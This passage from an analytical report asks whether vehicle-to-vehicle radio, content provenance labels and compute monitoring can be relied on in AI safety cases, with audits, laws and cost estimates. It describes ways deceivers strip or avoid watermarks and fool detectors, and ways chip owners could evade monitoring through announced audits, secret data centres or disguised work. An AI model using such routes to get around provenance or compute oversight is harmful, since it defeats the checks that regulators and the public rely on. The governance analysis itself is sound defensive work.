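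The two forecasts used different methods, but both assumed the mandate, so their agreement is no evidence that the mandate would happen. Bayless and colleagues had approached nearly 100 companies and interviewed almost half of them. Most were ready to invest in DSRC, but only if they expected a federal rule, and some suggested that the rule was inevitable. The interviews therefore showed that the forecast depended heavily on a single government decision, but they gave little independent evidence about how that decision would go, since the companies had no control over it.

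Even if everything had gone to plan, V2V would not yet be good enough for the car at the blind junction. Interpolating linearly between NHTSA's figures for 2025 and 2030 gives about 33% of vehicles with radios in 2026, so the car would receive no signal from about two in three hidden vehicles. Even without delays, a safety case that needed 95% coverage could not have relied on V2V until about 2045.

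### The smaller plan of 2024

Nine months after the withdrawal, the federal government published a new plan, U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024). It covers "vehicle-to-everything" communication (V2X), which includes messages between cars and equipment at the roadside, such as traffic signals. Its main targets are these:

| By | National Highway System with V2X | Junctions with signals in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | Vehicles |
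|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 25% | Two carmakers producing cars with the radios, or committed to doing so |
| 2031 | 50% | 50% | Five models capable of using the V2X band |
| 2036 | 100% | 85% | Six carmakers and 20 models |

The Department describes the targets as aspirational, with no mandate or dedicated federal funding behind them. Carmakers will decide how many new vehicles get the radios, and the Department concedes that some carmakers may not see a business case.

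The road targets are percentages, but the vehicle targets are numbers of carmakers and models. Twenty models could account for a large or tiny share of the cars on the road. The 2016 analysis projected that 78% of light vehicles would have radios by 2035, and the new plan has no comparable figure. Even if all the 2036 targets were met, someone writing a safety case might not know how likely a hidden car was to be broadcasting.

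The emphasis on roadside equipment avoids part of the old problem. A traffic signal that broadcasts is useful to the first car that can receive it, so buyers don't have to wait for other buyers. But roadside equipment only helps with a car hidden behind a building if it can detect that car and pass on a warning.

### Where things stand in 2026

The FCC adopted its rules for C-V2X in November 2024, according to *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Retrospective Analysis and Looking Into the Future* (2026), a review for the Department of Transportation. That gave carmakers the settled spectrum rules they had lacked since 2020.

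The Department is also funding three "accelerator" sites, in Arizona, Texas and Utah, through a $60 million programme. Each site must show that its system works before it gets money for the next phase. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* reports that Texas held its demonstration in July 2026 and Utah in August, and that Arizona planned to hold its own later in the year. Both demonstrations included cars with the manufacturer's own V2X equipment as well as add-on devices. During the Texas demonstration, a storm made the traffic signals hard to see, but the system kept warning drivers about red lights and people in the road.

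These results are useful, but they mostly concern communication between vehicles and the roadside. Both sites demonstrated signal priority for emergency vehicles, warnings about running a red light, and protection for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Texas added warnings about speed on bends and turning right on red, and Utah added priority for buses and messages for travellers. The Department's list does not include warnings from one ordinary car to another at a junction, which NHTSA's estimates of lives saved relied on. The scale is also very different from that of the mandate, which NHTSA had expected to cost between $2.2 billion and $2.9 billion in its first year.

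V2V has been specified in the United States, but its deployment is far below the coverage that a safety case for a driverless car would need. Roadside V2X is partly deployed in some places.

### China and Europe

China has installed much more roadside equipment. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports more than 11,000 roadside units and citywide C-V2X coverage in 20 cities, after six years of government support. But fewer than 30 mass-production models had the technology, and about 4% of vehicles had it in 2025. If that figure refers to new cars, as market figures often do, the share of all cars on the road is lower.

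The comparison with China suggests that the change of standard and the loss of spectrum don't fully explain what happened in the United States. China backed C-V2X and built thousands of roadside units, but most carmakers still didn't install it widely. This fits NHTSA's 2014 prediction that manufacturers would hold back unless forced to act. TechInsights forecasts a rise to about 25% by 2030, but only if the Chinese government tightens its requirements, especially for cars that can drive themselves under some conditions. The American forecasts similarly depended on future regulation.

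The choice of radio standard became a political dispute in Europe too. In 2019, the European Commission adopted rules that favoured the Wi-Fi-based standard, without requiring carmakers to install it. Member states' governments rejected the rules that July. Volkswagen still included Wi-Fi-based radios as standard equipment in the new Golf it launched later that year.

Volkswagen's decision counts against the strongest version of NHTSA's prediction, that no single manufacturer would have a reason to go first. General Motors had also announced V2V for some of its 2017 models. A company may accept a small benefit at first to gain experience or attract buyers. But coverage depends on radios in every manufacturer's cars, and one company can install them only in its own.

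### What self-driving cars relied on instead

In 2014, NHTSA asked the public whether V2V was essential to a workable self-driving car, a competitor to it or a useful addition. In the 2017 proposal, it observed that most existing automated systems relied on data from the vehicle's own sensors. It thought V2V could add significantly to those systems and might be a step towards widespread use of safe automated vehicles.

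Developers deployed driverless cars without waiting for vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication. Waymo, for example, has carried members of the public in Phoenix without a human driver since 2020, in cars that use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Hardly any nearby vehicles could have been broadcasting V2V messages, so V2V cannot have contributed much to the safety of those trips.

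The Department of Transportation's 2026 *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Retrospective Analysis and Looking Into the Future* reports that private companies interviewed in late 2024 said developers were designing automated vehicles to operate on existing roads. This evidence is fairly thin, since the researchers interviewed only five companies, one of them a carmaker. It also doesn't show whether any developer has relied on V2V in a published safety case. A safety case could rely on the vehicle's own sensors for most situations and still rely partly on V2V for a few difficult ones. The driverless services now on the road do show that a car can operate without V2V.

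At a blind junction, a car without V2V can approach slowly enough to stop for whatever comes into view, as a careful human driver would. This makes the journey slower, but the developer can test this behaviour and doesn't need anyone else to install a radio. A driver who runs a red light at high speed can still hit a car that is moving slowly or has already stopped. V2V might have given a few seconds' warning, and a safety case that does without it has to account for the remaining risk.

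### Did the technology fail, or did the regulators?

Supporters of V2V can argue that the technology did what they had promised. Vehicles of different types communicated in Ann Arbor, engineers reduced the false alarms, and the Texas system worked in heavy rain. In Wyoming, average annual crashes fell by 42% where roadside units sent alerts to connected vehicles, according to the 2026 *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Retrospective Analysis and Looking Into the Future*. Most organisations that commented in 2017 wanted a mandate. On this view, one federal agency proposed a sensible rule, but before the rule could take effect, another agency took away the spectrum that V2V needed.

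NHTSA cited new communication technology and the change in the spectrum rules when it withdrew the proposal, and radio failure was not the reason. If NHTSA had met its target of issuing a final rule in 2019, carmakers would have been preparing to install DSRC when the FCC made its decision, and the FCC might have found it harder to take the spectrum.

The argument is weaker on how much good V2V would have done. The trials showed that cars could exchange messages and warn drivers, but the estimates of lives saved came largely from simulators. The Wyoming result is encouraging, but it concerns roadside alerts, and a fall in crashes alone doesn't show how much of it the alerts caused. An early mandate could also have locked the country into a standard that part of the industry was about to abandon. NHTSA recognised this danger in 2014, when it asked whether a government intervening in a network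 market might choose the wrong technology.

The supporters' case matters for deciding whether to try again, but it would have been little help to a developer who had counted on V2V arriving. In 2017, such a developer could have pointed to a successful trial, a detailed proposal and broad industry support. But NHTSA had not issued a final rule, the FCC was considering other uses for the spectrum, and most of the companies that Bayless and colleagues interviewed would invest only if they expected a mandate. All of this was public before any carmaker would have had to install a radio.

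## Can content provenance be relied on yet?

Content provenance is information about who or what made a file and how it has changed since, either attached to the file or hidden inside it. It has progressed much further than V2V. AI companies had attached billions of machine-readable labels to images and videos by March 2026, and since August the European Union and California have both required AI companies to mark what their systems produce. But both audits of the big social platforms, in 2025 and 2026, found AI-generated posts with no visible label, including some that the generator had marked.

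Suppose a company wants to release a model whose videos look like camera footage. Some users will try to pass the videos off as real, but the company argues that the harm is tolerable because provenance information will let viewers tell where a video came from. The company can test whether its model marks every video, but not whether someone who sees a recopied version on another company's app will ever learn about the mark.

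Viewers need help telling real videos from AI-generated ones. In Brumfiel's *OpenAI's Sora app may be going away*, Hany Farid, a UC Berkeley professor who studies digital images, describes a recent experiment in which participants told them apart with about 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They did worse on the real videos than on the fakes because they no longer trusted their eyes.

### Following one video

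The generator first writes a record of the video's origin into the file. The usual format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with hundreds of members, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. These records are publicly called Content Credentials. A record lists facts such as which tool made the file and whether the tool used generative AI. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the video that would change if anyone altered the video.

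The company then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against the company's public certificate and the hash against the video. If both match, the checker knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the video since. The checker still has to trust the signer that the record is true. A camera that supports C2PA can do the same for a real photograph.

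The generator may also embed a watermark. Google's SynthID, for example, changes a picture in ways that people can't see but Google's detector can pick up. Each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. A signed record can hold a detailed history, but many programs drop it when they save or convert a file. A watermark survives more handling because it is part of the picture, but it holds little information and is useless without the right detector.

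If the user then trims the video, the editing software has to read the existing record, add an entry for the edit and sign the new version. The recorded history can end at any program that doesn't support C2PA. When the user uploads the video, the platform has to find the record or watermark, keep it and show a label. Finally, the viewer has to notice and understand the label.

The developer controls the signature and the watermark. Every later step depends on infrastructure run by others, except at companies such as Google and Meta that also own a platform.

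### What the platforms displayed

The best evidence on how well platforms label AI-generated content comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Over three weeks, it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

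Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, from March 2026, that used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube roughly half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

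These tests were easy in that the files came from well-known companies and all five platforms had promised to label synthetic media. Someone who wants to deceive people can pick a tool from a less cooperative company, so the platforms would probably label a smaller share of deceptive posts. But both audits took place before the new legal duties began, and the platforms may have improved since.

The second audit also found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. So Content Credentials can lead to correct labels when the AI company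 adds them and the platform uses them.

Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users. Platforms also remove the data. The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the record, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, inside the description. One video is a tiny sample, but removal has lasting effects because anyone who downloads the copy and posts it elsewhere starts with no record.

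The platforms' promises have been a poor guide to what viewers see. MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (May 2024) reported that TikTok was starting to label images and videos made with other companies' tools by reading their Content Credentials. Seventeen months later, the first audit found that TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but none of the other AI videos. A safety case that treated the announcement as proof that the labels worked would have been wrong during the audit.

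Observers disagree about whether the obstacle is technical. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI was more cautious after the first audit, and asked companies to say exactly what was blocking them if the difficulties were real. The results for OpenAI's files support Quinn's view, at least for files that arrive with their record intact, though restoring a record that another program has dropped is harder.

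A rough calculation shows how much the later links matter. Suppose 70% of deceptive videos come from tools that mark their output, a platform labels 67% of those (the best result from March), and half of viewers notice the label. The 70% and the half are invented figures. Viewers would then notice a label in about 23% of viewings ($0.7 \times 0.67 \times 0.5 \approx 0.23$). At Instagram's labeling rate of 14%, that falls to 5%. The developer could raise the 70% by marking its files more reliably, but even at 100%, viewers would notice a label in only 34% of viewings on the platform with the 67% labeling rate.

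### Do labels change what people believe?

A label's position affects how many people see it. YouTube used to put its AI label inside the expanded description, where viewers had to click to find it. According to the marketing company Passionfruit (2026), YouTube moved the label in May 2026 to directly below long videos and onto the picture for Shorts, its short videos. Indicator's second audit took place in March, before this change, so it may have counted YouTube labels that few viewers would have seen.

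Experiments suggest that labels affect belief. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large. An AI label can make people more cautious, but it doesn't help them tell an honest use of AI from a dishonest one.

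Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested fuller provenance details in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed social media posts to 595 people in the same two countries. The details often led participants to doubt deceptive images, especially when they showed that an image combined several pictures. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest images. This is a concern for honest photographers because so many programs and platforms damage records.

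In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched a fake video of a person confessing to a crime or some other wrongdoing. Some who were warned that the video was fake, and believed the warning, still relied on the video when judging whether the person was guilty. If this holds outside the laboratory, a safety case cannot show that viewers will not be misled just by showing that they can tell where a video came from.

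All three studies showed the label or warning to participants who had reason to pay attention. Someone scrolling through hundreds of posts is likely to take in less.

### Avoiding the marks

Provenance marks work least well against people who want to deceive, who are the people they are most needed to stop. These people can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output, or remove or damage the marks afterwards. They can also attach a misleading mark to a real video to make people doubt it.

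Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make it easier to avoid marking because the user may be able to switch it off. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) listed open-weight models among four areas that needed strengthening in the second draft of a voluntary European code of practice on marking AI-generated content. The others were privacy, the integrity of the provenance chain and public reporting.

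Detectors can help when no label appears, but so far they are patchy. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled all but one of them. Google's detector did better in a small test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. Google's Gemini chatbot recognised all five images from Google's own generator after the visible watermark was gone.

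Even a perfect detector of this kind can only show whether one company's system made the file. If Google's detector finds nothing, the image may be real or may come from a competitor's system. A fact-checker who wants to know more has to try other companies' detectors one by one.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The main European rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Providers, meaning the companies that put AI systems on the market, must mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. Their marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible.

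The rule began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had given generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. That group includes most of the well-known systems, so the duty has applied to them for only a few days.

Deployers, the businesses and other organisations that use AI systems, have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt only if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that an invisible mark from the provider doesn't meet this duty, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools.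 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Two gaps in the AI Act mean that viewers may see no label even when a provider complies fully. First, the Commission gives a private person who generates deepfakes and spreads them on social media as an example of a use outside the Act. The generator's provider must still mark the file, but the person posting it doesn't have to label it. Second, Article 50 places no duty on platforms that merely host other people's files.

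The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, fills in the technical detail. Providers that sign it promise to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, to offer free detectors, and to keep existing marks, where feasible, when their systems transform a file. By 2 February 2027, they must also have a shared way to direct a checker to the right detector. IPTC (2026) notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata, although the code doesn't name it. In IPTC's view, no current technology meets all four of the legal criteria.

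According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, Midjourney and TikTok are not on the list and will have to show in some other way that they obey the law. According to the July regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies.

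California's plan covers more of the chain. An analysis for the California Assembly describes three steps: label AI-generated content as fake, label much real content as real, and display both labels prominently. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was due to start on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment moved the date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027. The act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detector. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

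On 30 September 2026, the governor signed a further amendment on the platforms' duties. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must look for provenance data, show users whether the data identifies a file as AI-generated or camera-made, and let them inspect it. A link to another website is enough to meet the inspection duty. The platform must not knowingly strip the data "to the extent technically feasible", and it may ignore data that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard. The duties concern existing provenance data, so a fake uploaded without any can appear unlabelled.

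A second amendment, SB 1000, became law the same day (CalMatters, 2026). While it was pending, TechInformed reported that it would remove the million-user threshold. Removing it would matter most for small generators, which a deceiver might otherwise choose because they don't have to mark their output.

| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New generators must mark output; organisations must label deepfakes | Large providers must mark output and offer a detector |
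| 2 December 2026 | Generators on the market before August must also mark output | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Large platforms must detect and show provenance data |
| 2 February 2027 | Code signatories must make their detectors work together | |
| 1 January 2028 | | Duties begin for makers of cameras and other capture devices |

### What honest publishers gain

Defenders of provenance can reply that it shouldn't be judged by whether it catches every fake. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, concedes that transparency alone can't prevent election misinformation. It presents the law as another tool for voters and journalists who want to check where something came from. Farid's results suggest a use for such a tool. It is hard to prove that a video is real when the only evidence is that nobody has found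 signs of forgery, and a valid signature adds positive evidence.

This benefit doesn't require high coverage, and V2V offered its first buyers nothing comparable. Suppose an election office signs every video it publishes, and a fake announcement about polling hours begins to circulate. A journalist can check the office's genuine videos and see that the fake lacks its signature, whether 1% or 90% of other videos are signed.

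Content provenance supports some fairly specific safety claims. A developer could argue that a named publisher can prove a file is its own, that a newsroom with the right software can confirm this, and that officials can therefore rebut some fakes faster. This is mostly what Bernardi and colleagues call remedy, which limits the damage after a fake has begun to spread. Provenance does not support the claim that ordinary viewers will recognise a fake when they first see it. Most real videos have no visible record either, so viewers can infer very little from a missing label.

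Even the narrower claims hold only if the publisher keeps its signing key secure and the checker has either a copy with the record intact or access to the original. A signature also can't show that a scene was genuine, since a photograph of a staged event can be signed too.

Some honest people may also have good reason not to sign. Someone filming police violence may not want the file to identify them, and WITNESS warned that it is unclear what counts as personal data in signed metadata. The final European code encourages providers to leave out privacy-sensitive information. But if audiences come to expect a signature, they may distrust the people who most need to stay anonymous.

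### How far provenance has got

Content provenance is partly deployed. C2PA has published its standard, major generators mark large numbers of files, and some platforms show many of the labels. That puts it further along than V2V between cars in the United States. But a safety case cannot yet assume that most viewers will learn when a realistic video is AI-generated, because the best platforms missed a third of the files in an easy test and the people most likely to cause harm can avoid the marks. Provenance may already be reliable enough for a newsroom checking signed files from a publisher it works with, and the two can test that themselves.

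New audits in 2027 could change this assessment for AI-generated files, since California law will by then require the largest platforms to show the provenance data they find. Reliable provenance for real photographs will take longer, because California's requirements for camera makers begin in 2028 and people keep their phones and cameras for years. Plenty of genuine footage will still be unsigned well after that.

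## Can compute monitoring be relied on yet?

Compute monitoring means any way for an outside party to learn who holds or uses large amounts of AI computing power, and what they use it for. As of December 2026, parts of it work. The US government licenses exports of advanced chips, Nvidia can check roughly where some of its chips are, and the European Union requires developers to report their largest training runs. But nobody has a dependable way to confirm what a data centre has been computing when its owner wants to hide it.

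Compute monitoring has an advantage over provenance records, which can break at any of thousands of programs and websites. A few companies make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and running them in large numbers takes a big building and a lot of power. In a hypothetical safety case, a developer might therefore argue that it can safely publish its training methods, because anyone who used them to train a dangerous model would need so many chips that a government would notice and could step in.

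### How many chips a large model takes

Rules on AI often single out training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second in a number format common in training. If it averages 40% of that speed, a 90-day run at the threshold needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 90 \times 86{,}400} \approx 32{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

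Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them, but still thousands.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide monitoring into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers' declarations about their large-scale computing are true, and that nobody is doing undeclared large-scale computing, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one. The safety argument above depends mostly on the second task, which is harder.

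| Layer | What it would reveal | Furthest point reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export records | Who bought controlled chips, and for which country | Partly deployed |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip now | Proposed |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Partly deployed |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents large amounts of computing | Partly deployed for some customers; specified for foreign customers in general |
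| Training-run reports | Which developers have trained very large models | Partly deployed |
| Hardware attestation | What the chips have run | Proposed, with some components in use |

### Export records and location checks

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A licence shows where a chip is supposed to go, but the buyer may resell it. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

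A registry would track each chip as it changes owners, and a location check would test whether the chip is where the registry lists it. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. Extra delay can make a chip seem further away than it is, but no signal can travel faster than light.

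Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and combines signal timing with server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that buy Nvidia chips and rent them out) outside the United States to use the tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

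Nvidia gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough for export control, which depends on telling Malaysia from China. Coverage is the larger problem. Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre chips, so the 100,000 covered by the tool are a few per cent at most, and officials worry most about chips whose owners won't install it.

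### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location checking. Reuters (2025) reported that eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 to make chipmakers add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

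Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the text. The other two bills mainly restrict supply. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

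Even if the defence bill passes with the Chip Security Act in it, exported chips may not have to report their location. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", but periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as one. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a buyer with something to hide could prepare for the visit. The committee's version also allows, but doesn't require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

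More advanced mechanisms could take much longer. The department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If Congress enacted those deadlines this month, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. The final text may differ. An earlier proposal for the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, would have begun with an assessment of possible mechanisms.

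Industry has disputed whether location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, points to working prototypes on H100 chips and argues that engineers can't meet the demand to prove the technology at global scale before anyone may deploy it. Nvidia has since decided to impose its own tool on neoclouds, which weakens the claim that location checks are infeasible but doesn't show that they work against an owner who resists.

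### Who rents the chips

A developer that owns no chips can train a model by renting them from a cloud company. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal set out these duties in detail, but the department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed a year later.

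A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. An H100 has about 15,800 points under the US export rules, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for a year, those chips could perform about $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold above.

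Nvidia has reportedly begun asking neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips. This gives Nvidia information about the rental market that no government has, but it has not published the requirements and can change them at any time.

Customer checks reveal a name, which may belong to a front company, and little about what the customer does with the chips. They are also designed for customers that are people or companies, and checking the identity of an AI agent that rents computing by itself is a separate problem.

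### Reports of large training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the US federal government about training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, the results of safety tests on those models, and any very large computing clusters they owned. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The revocation moved this infrastructure back down the scale, and a safety case written in 2024 that relied on the reports would have immediately lost its support.

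The European Union's reporting duty has lasted longer. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2025, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. At the speed assumed above, about 3,200 H100s would perform that many operations in 90 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. California's SB 53 covers developers based on a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but it requires safety frameworks and incident reports instead of notice of each run.

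The European duty applies to companies that put their models on the EU market, and these companies count their own compute. It gives officials early notice of models from developers who intend to obey the law. The developer who wants to publish its training methods is worried about people who don't intend to obey the law, and they would have no reason to file a report.

### Proving what the chips have run

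To catch a developer who lies, inspectors need evidence that doesn't come from the developer. With *hardware attestation*, the chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key stored inside it. Some of the components are already widely used to protect ordinary customers. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing hides a customer's data from whoever owns the machine. Baker and colleagues propose adding logs of the chip's activity that inspectors could analyse without seeing the secrets inside.

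Rival governments would struggle to trust such logs. An American-designed chip in a Chinese data centre might have a hidden flaw that favours the Americans, and whoever holds the chip can try to tamper with it. Baker and colleagues also warn that owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

External devices avoid some of this because engineers could fit them to existing chips. Inspectors could tap the data that passes between chips, or rerun a sample of a developer's declared work on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. Power meters would help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the site did. If the declared training accounts for 60% of the chips' capacity but the power readings suggest that they ran at 90%, the owner would have to explain the difference.

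Researchers are working on the components of compute monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network-level record of the data going into and out of a cluster. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but they would still have to work out whether that use broke a rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automated review of the code itself, and warns that users might disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

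If two governments don't trust the monitoring, they have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which they switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but the owners would lose all the income from running AI models on those chips.

### Time and cost

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, gives the most optimistic estimate. It found that, under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made toward that goal". One scheme would require companies to build and install special-purpose verification hardware, and according to the report, some agreements will probably need major investment.

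Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they expect people to be able to get round the on-chip and external devices until research advances substantially, and they want pilot programmes and hired attackers to test the designs. In 2026, the think tank IFP was still recommending that the US government help set up a consortium to build prototypes and testbeds. The Oxford estimate counts from the start of a serious effort, so, like NHTSA's V2V tables, it doesn't forecast a date.

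Published cost estimates cover only small parts of compute monitoring. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the act would require about $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031. That figure excludes spending by chipmakers and their customers, and the act concerns where chips are, which is much cheaper to check than what they have run.

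Some methods could start sooner because they don't need new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simple new check, in which the seller asks a buyer at short notice to send back some randomly chosen chips. If a buyer had diverted a tenth of a large shipment, a request for 20 chips would have an 88% chance of including at least one that was missing ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). Someone else would have to punish any violations these checks detect.

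Whistleblower programmes need even less equipment. In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes ready to use but can't say how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

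### What a count of chips misses

Monitoring covers only the chips that somebody has agreed, or been forced, to submit to it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that checks on declared chips can't rule out training in secret data centres. An export law also does little about chips exported before it took effect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to enforce an international agreement, covers only specialised AI chips. It leaves to further research whether ordinary processors and gaming graphics cards could also be used to break the rules.

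The computing needed for a given ability also falls as methods improve. Suppose it halves every year (an invented rate). A model that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in three years and 1,000 in five. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but would then have to watch far more sites, most of them doing harmless work. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models the same pressure. As the cost of copying a capability falls, more people have a private incentive to acquire it. Our invented developer would speed this up by publishing its methods, so its release would weaken the protection it relies on.

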